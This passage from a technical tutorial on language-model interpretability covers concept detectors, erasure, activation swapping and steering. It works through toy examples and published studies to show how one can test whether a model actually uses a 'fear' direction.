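Reporting only that a text scored above the threshold loses information, because the chance that the concept is present depends on how far above the threshold the score is. Even an excellent detector, with 95% detection and 5% false alarms, shows this. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width with and without the concept, those error rates correspond to an AUROC of 0.99. If the concept is fear and it occurs in 1% of texts, a text exactly at the threshold still has a 1% chance of containing fear, because that score is equally likely whether or not fear is present. The chance is 21% at one standard deviation above the threshold and 88% at two.

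Neighbouring concepts further reduce the share of alarms that are correct, because they are often more common than the concept itself. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 texts are fearful, 900 express some other strong feeling and 9,000 are neutral. If the detector flags 1% of the neutral texts and 40% of the other emotional ones, it raises 90 + 360 = 450 false alarms, and 17% of its alarms are correct. A researcher who had measured false alarms only on neutral text would have expected 49% to be correct.

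Reading a random sample of the flagged texts gives a direct estimate of what share of them are fearful, without assuming anything about how common fear is. It doesn't show how many fearful texts the detector missed. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 texts are fearful, and the detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Only 5 of the 9,410 unflagged texts are then fearful, so reading 100 unflagged texts would probably turn up none. To estimate the share of fearful texts the detector misses, the researcher has to collect fearful texts in a way that doesn't depend on the score, for example by asking people to write about times when they were afraid.

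## Whether the model uses what the plane picks out

If the fear plane has passed every test so far and its error rates stay low on new subjects and formats, the researcher can claim that the model's activations carry information about fear. Harding's account also requires that the model use this information, which the researcher can't yet claim. She built the plane by averaging and subtracting activations, without involving the later layers, which determine what the model does with those activations.

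### A direction that is mostly bystander

A hypothetical model's activation has only two entries. One records whether someone is in danger, and the other records whether it is night. The model's output, a score for advising someone to run, equals the danger entry, so the night entry has no effect on it.

Most of the researcher's frightening scenes happen at night, so her fearful prompts average (1, 3) on the danger and night axes, while her calm prompts average (0, 0). The contrast direction is the difference, (1, 3), which has a cosine of 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 with the danger axis. The night component accounts for 90% of the direction's squared length.

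This direction classifies her texts very well, with an AUROC of 0.987 if the two entries vary independently within each group on bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The night entry alone would reach 0.983 and the danger entry alone only 0.76, so almost all of the detector's success comes from the night entry, which the model does not use.

The problem appears in texts where danger and night don't occur together. A text about someone in danger by day, at (1, 0), has a cosine of only 0.32 with the contrast direction, while a text about a peaceful night, at (0, 3), has a cosine of 0.95.

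### Three ways to intervene

To find out what the model uses, the researcher has to change the activation while the model runs and see what happens to the output. She can do this in three ways. With Q as the table whose columns are the plane's two perpendicular axes, QQᵀh is the part of the activation h that lies in the plane. The interventions are

adding: h′ = h + αv, where v is a direction in the plane and α sets the strength

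erasing: h′ = h − QQᵀ(h − μ), where μ is the average activation over ordinary text

swapping: h′ = h + QQᵀ(h_donor − h), where h_donor comes from another text

Adding a direction to the activations, the usual form of steering, tests whether later layers respond to a shift along that direction. Erasing the activations' component in the plane tests whether the model's processing of this particular text depends on that component. Swapping the in-plane components of two real texts tests whether their difference in the plane is enough to make the model treat one text like the other.

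In the toy model, adding the contrast direction (1, 3) to a calm text raises the output from 0 to 1, the level of a typical fearful text. But adding enough of any direction with some danger in it would do the same. The table shows the other two interventions, applied only to the contrast direction. Erasure resets the text's component along that direction to 0, the calm average.

| Text | Activation | Normal output | Output after erasing | Output of a calm daytime text after a swap from this text |
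|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger at night | (1, 3) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Peaceful day | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Danger by day | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Peaceful night | (0, 3) | 0 | −0.9 | 0.9 |

Erasing this direction hardly affects the model's response to danger by day, and a swap from a peaceful night makes the model advise running when nobody is in danger. She would miss both failures if she tested only dangerous nights and peaceful days, which is mostly what her prompts contain. On those texts, erasing and swapping would both seem to confirm that the model uses this direction. Interventions, like detection, therefore need texts that separate the concept from what usually appears with it.

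A second axis that mixed danger and night in different proportions would fix the swap. The plane would then contain both entries, and the swap would copy each correctly. The alignment score would still be wrong, because a peaceful night would lie in the plane and score 1.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) reported the best-known erasure experiments in *Amnesic Probing*. They studied BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words, and asked which grammatical properties it uses to predict a word. To erase a property, they trained a linear classifier to read it from the activations, removed the directions that the classifier relied on, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

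Removing anything from an activation can do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Accuracy of a probe | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasing | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
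| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could detect where a phrase starts 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing, yet erasing this information didn't hurt word prediction. Erasing part of speech did far more damage than the random control. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between how accurately probes detected a property and how much it mattered for word prediction, although six properties are too few to rule one out.

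The last row shows why the control matters. Erasing grammatical relations did a lot of damage, but it removed 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much.

A second control tested whether the erasure had removed other information. The researchers gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its final step. For part of speech, accuracy recovered fully, to 97.3%. For grammatical relations, it reached only 73.8%, so the erasure had evidently removed more than the labels.

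The result for phrase boundaries applies to one layer and one task. Elazar and colleagues erased the information just before the final prediction, and they suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier stage. In the table, BERT could also see the word it was predicting. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. This small difference suggests that BERT may use phrase ends when the word is hidden.

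Erasing 12 parts of speech took 264 directions, but the fear researcher's plane has only two. If she erases it and the model's behaviour stays the same, the model may be getting its information about fear from elsewhere in the activation, a possibility that Bürger and colleagues' truth plane illustrates. Later methods aim to remove a property with less damage to other information in the activation. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) covers two of them. Mean projection removes only the contrast direction, the line between the two groups' averages.

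She should also reset the in-plane part to its average, as in the formula above, rather than to zero. Setting it to zero would remove the average activation's in-plane part as well, and the resulting damage could be mistaken for evidence that the model relies on the concept of fear.

### Swapping a gender direction in GPT-J

Fabien Roger, writing for SaferAI, gave an early example of swapping activations along a single direction. He used the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and pairs of sentences such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". If one direction carries all the model's information about gender at some layer, then combining the first sentence's component along it with the rest of the second sentence's activation should produce the first sentence's output.

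The directions that ordinary linear probes found did almost as badly on this test as a direction taken from the difference between the output weights for "she" and "he". A method called RLACE, which looks for the direction whose removal leaves linear classifiers unable to tell the groups apart, did much better. So did Roger's own method, which searched directly for the direction that made the swaps work. Both methods used only simple English examples, such as "She took" followed by "her", but their directions also worked to some extent on French sentences, so they were probably not just replacing one English pronoun with another.

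Roger cautions that a direction that carried everything in the activation would get a perfect score, because copying more than gender doesn't lower the score. He therefore also tried the gender direction on unrelated concepts, such as politics. He also cautions that the test needs pairs of sentences that differ in only one respect, which are easy to write for gender but hard for most concepts. His attempt to find a direction for American political leanings didn't work well.

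He later became less enthusiastic about his method. It worked much less well on ordinary web text with the names and pronouns swapped, while removing the difference between the groups' averages still worked reasonably well. Removing the gender direction also didn't consistently reduce bias on standard tests. The search may have found something specific to the five sentence patterns in his training data. These results are mildly encouraging for contrast directions, which come from a cruder procedure but held up better on varied text.

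### Can a swap create the effect it seems to find?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how a swap can succeed even when the model doesn't normally use the direction. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x) and produces

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first hidden value changes with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third both changes with the input and affects the output.

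We can now swap along the direction halfway between the first two, (1, 1, 0)/√2, from an input of 5 into an input of 1. Their hidden values, (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the second and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The swap produces this match by using a difference in the disconnected value to switch on the dormant one, though the result makes the direction look as if it carries the input.

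Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Earlier work had shown that the model passes along a signal about which name came first. Makelov and colleagues used an optimisation method, distributed alignment search, to find the direction along which swapping activations most effectively reversed the model's preference between the names.

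They did this inside a feed-forward step that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and separately in the residual stream, which every later layer reads. The feed-forward step has 3,072 hidden units but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity don't affect its output. The table shows how far each swap reduced the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one. At 100%, the two names are equally likely on average, and above that the wrong name is more likely.

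| What the swap copied | Feed-forward step | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Copying a single direction in the feed-forward step had a large effect, but copying the entire activation slightly helped the model get the answer right. Removing the part of the direction that can't influence the output also eliminated most of its effect. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so the second check there removed the part that the attention heads doing most of this task can't read. The researchers also found an effective direction in the feed-forward step after replacing the step's weights with random numbers, so the existence of such a direction reveals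 little about what the step had learned.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the direction of the third hidden value, (0, 0, 1), which alone carries the input to the output in the small network, fails the same check. Part of this direction also lies where the output weights can't respond, and without that part, a swap from input 5 into input 1 raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

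That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. If we rescale it to length 1, the swap recovers the full effect. But rescaling the supposedly illusory direction also recovers its full effect, because this network's output depends on only one combination of the hidden values. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful one does. So Wu and colleagues are right that the check doesn't distinguish faithful directions from illusory ones in the small network. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where the feed-forward step's output has 768 dimensions rather than one.

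They also argue that the GPT-2 result is too weak to need explaining. The swap in the feed-forward step changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they consider a failure to find any structure. They note that a large percentage change in log-odds can be trivial if the model gave both names nearly equal odds to begin with. But GPT-2 gave the right name odds of about 33 to 1, and reducing the average log-odds by 46.7% brings that to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a single component that shifts the odds this much matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

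The two groups still disagree about what should count as an explanation. Wu and colleagues regard a direction that changes the output as a fact about the network, even if its effects normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that every feed-forward step between two communicating components contains such cancelling signals. It matters more to the fear researcher that both groups found a strong effect in the residual stream, where she builds her plane. She is also less likely to have landed on a dormant pathway, because she didn't search for a direction that maximises an effect on the output. But the swap from a peaceful night in the toy model shows that an ordinary contrast direction can produce the same kind of error, by making the model use a difference that it wouldn't otherwise use.

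### Why the same push works on some texts and not others

Steering with the same direction can also change the output as intended on one text, but do nothing or push the output the wrong way on another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering worked better when the differences within individual contrast pairs pointed in similar directions.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* offers a more detailed explanation. It measures how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability P of next tokens that go with it, such as "afraid" or "screamed" for fear. For a small push, the change in P is approximately a product of three factors:

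change in P ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the push changes the model's scores for possible next tokens, whether or not those tokens express the concept. Alignment, which is unrelated to the alignment score, is the correlation between these changes and the set of tokens that express the concept, so it can be negative. Responsiveness depends only on the text. Since each token either belongs to the set or doesn't, responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the probability that the next token belongs to the set. If fear words have a 10% chance of coming next in a ghost story, responsiveness is 0.3. If they have a 0.01% chance in a soup recipe, it is 0.01, and the same capacity and alignment would produce a thirtieth of the effect.

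The study steered four models with contrast directions for 50 concepts on 16,000 passages of web text. It compared cases in the top quarter for each factor with cases in the bottom quarter. The effect of steering was 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, steering towards a concept could make the model express it less.

These factors depend on the text as well as the direction. For a given text, the models were sensitive to only a few dozen dimensions out of thousands (a median of 23 to 47, depending on the model), and these dimensions varied from text to text. In most of the models, the best directions for promoting the same concept in two different texts had a cosine below 0.2. A direction that was best for one text kept at most 40% of its alignment on another, and less than 10% in early layers.

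When the study restricted linear probes to the 128 directions with the highest capacity, their median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. The unrestricted probes had evidently been relying on directions that predict the concept but hardly affect the output, like the night entry in the toy model. Contrast directions had 26% more capacity than probes and 90% more than random directions.

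Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, offers a geometric explanation for the same unevenness. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so their directions must overlap, and pushing along one also disturbs others. According to the hypothesis, each text's activation has a cylinder around it, whose axis is the main path from the concept's absence to its presence. The plane perpendicular to the axis, which is not a contrast plane, has sensitive sectors where the concept appears quickly and others where it appears slowly. A steering vector usually has a part off the axis, and the vector's effect depends on whether that part points into a sensitive sector.

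Gao reports finding such cylinders for 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B. Pushing harder off the axis made the concept appear earlier but also made the text break down earlier. Pushing only along the axis gave the most stable output. Researchers can predict the size of the off-axis push from the axis, but not where the sensitive sectors are, so the hypothesis explains why steering fails on some texts but can't be used to predict which ones. It seems compatible with the finding that alignment varies with context, though a researcher can at least calculate alignment for each text.

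### Contrast directions compared with other directions

Steering experiments often lack a good comparison, because a large enough push in any direction will change the output. In preliminary experiments on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, researchers rotated the last token's activation towards different directions while keeping its norm constant, and measured how far the activation near the end of the model moved. The contrast directions came from contrasts such as English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, or male and female, with 30 prompts on each side.

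The models largely suppressed the changes made by small rotations. Contrast directions overcame this suppression at much smaller angles than random directions did. Directions from sparse autoencoders mostly behaved like random ones, even when their features were active on the text. The random directions were differences between activations of unrelated web texts. Such differences follow the activations' natural variation, which makes them a tougher comparison than arbitrary directions. The pattern held when the researchers let the norm change, measured the output probabilities instead, or intervened at a later layer.

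This is good evidence that the models respond differently to these contrast directions than to typical variation. But the experiments measured the size of the response, not its content, so a strong response doesn't show that the model treated the direction as the intended concept. In one case, a strong response did match the concept. Rotating Qwen's activation by about 20° towards Mandarin made about 80% of the output tokens Mandarin. But switching language changes almost every word that follows, and fear may have a much subtler effect.

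### What steering implies about unsteered text

Suppose the researcher adds her fear direction to the model's activations on a calm text, and the model starts writing about dread. This shows that later layers can turn the added activity into fearful output, but not that the model had any activity along the direction when it processed the original text, or even that it normally produces such activity when a text is frightening. In the small network, for example, the second hidden value is always 0 without intervention, yet changing it affects the output more than changing either of the other two. The added activity may also be far larger than any that occurs naturally. In Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, steering to a cosine of 0.7 left the models barely able to predict ordinary text.

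Failed steering is just as inconclusive. The model may have represented fear in a text where no fear word could plausibly come next, so steering had little effect on the output. It may have finished using the information in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suggest for phrase boundaries. It may hold copies at other tokens that the researcher didn't change. Makelov and colleagues also mention backup components that are normally inactive but take over when someone disturbs the main ones. And if the model doesn't use most of the direction, the change may have been too small along the part it does use.

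### The swap that would count most

Swapping the in-plane part of the activation between real texts avoids the worst of these problems, because the texts determine the size of the change. To test the fear plane, the researcher needs a question whose answer should depend on danger. For example, every text could be a scene in a tent followed by "Should Priya stay where she is or leave?" The researcher makes the swap at the last token before the answer and records the probability of "leave".

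The table uses invented results, for a base text in which Priya is safe, to show what a strong case would look like.

| What the swap copies into the safe text | Donor | Probability of "leave" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 5% |
| The whole activation | Frightening, no fear words | 80% |
| The part in the fear plane | Frightening, no fear words | 62% |
| The part in the fear plane | Crossword containing "terrified" | 7% |
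| The part in a matched random plane | Frightening, no fear words | 6% |
| Everything outside the fear plane | Frightening, no fear words | 15% |

Copying the whole activation shows how much any swap at this layer and token could achieve, and swapping only the part in the fear plane achieves most of that. The crossword donor tests whether the plane transfers vocabulary instead of danger. The researcher should add donors for other concepts the plane might transfer, such as a peaceful night. In the last row, the model receives everything from the frightening text except its in-plane part, and it mostly continues as if Priya were safe. The rest of the activation therefore doesn't carry the same information equally well.

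Two activations usually differ very little within a random plane, so an unadjusted swap there would do almost nothing. If the change within the fear plane is 10 units, the researcher should scale up the change in each random plane to 10 units. She should use many of these matched planes, since any one could be ineffective by chance. After every swap, she should rescale the activation to its original norm, so that a change in length can't explain the difference between the planes' effects.

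She should run the same swaps in reverse, copying from safe texts into frightening ones, and predict the direction of each change before seeing the results. The texts should come from subjects and formats she didn't use to build the plane. If the effect held across them, she would have good evidence that the model uses something in the plane to respond to danger, at least at this layer and for this kind of question.

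Even this would support the in-plane coordinates more than the alignment score. A terrified text and a deeply calm one can have the same score, but swapping in their in-plane parts should move the answer in opposite directions. To test the score, she could erase the plane from the model's activations on many ordinary texts and check whether its answers change more where the score was high. If they don't, the score is a poor guide to how much the model relies on the plane, even if the model does use something in it.
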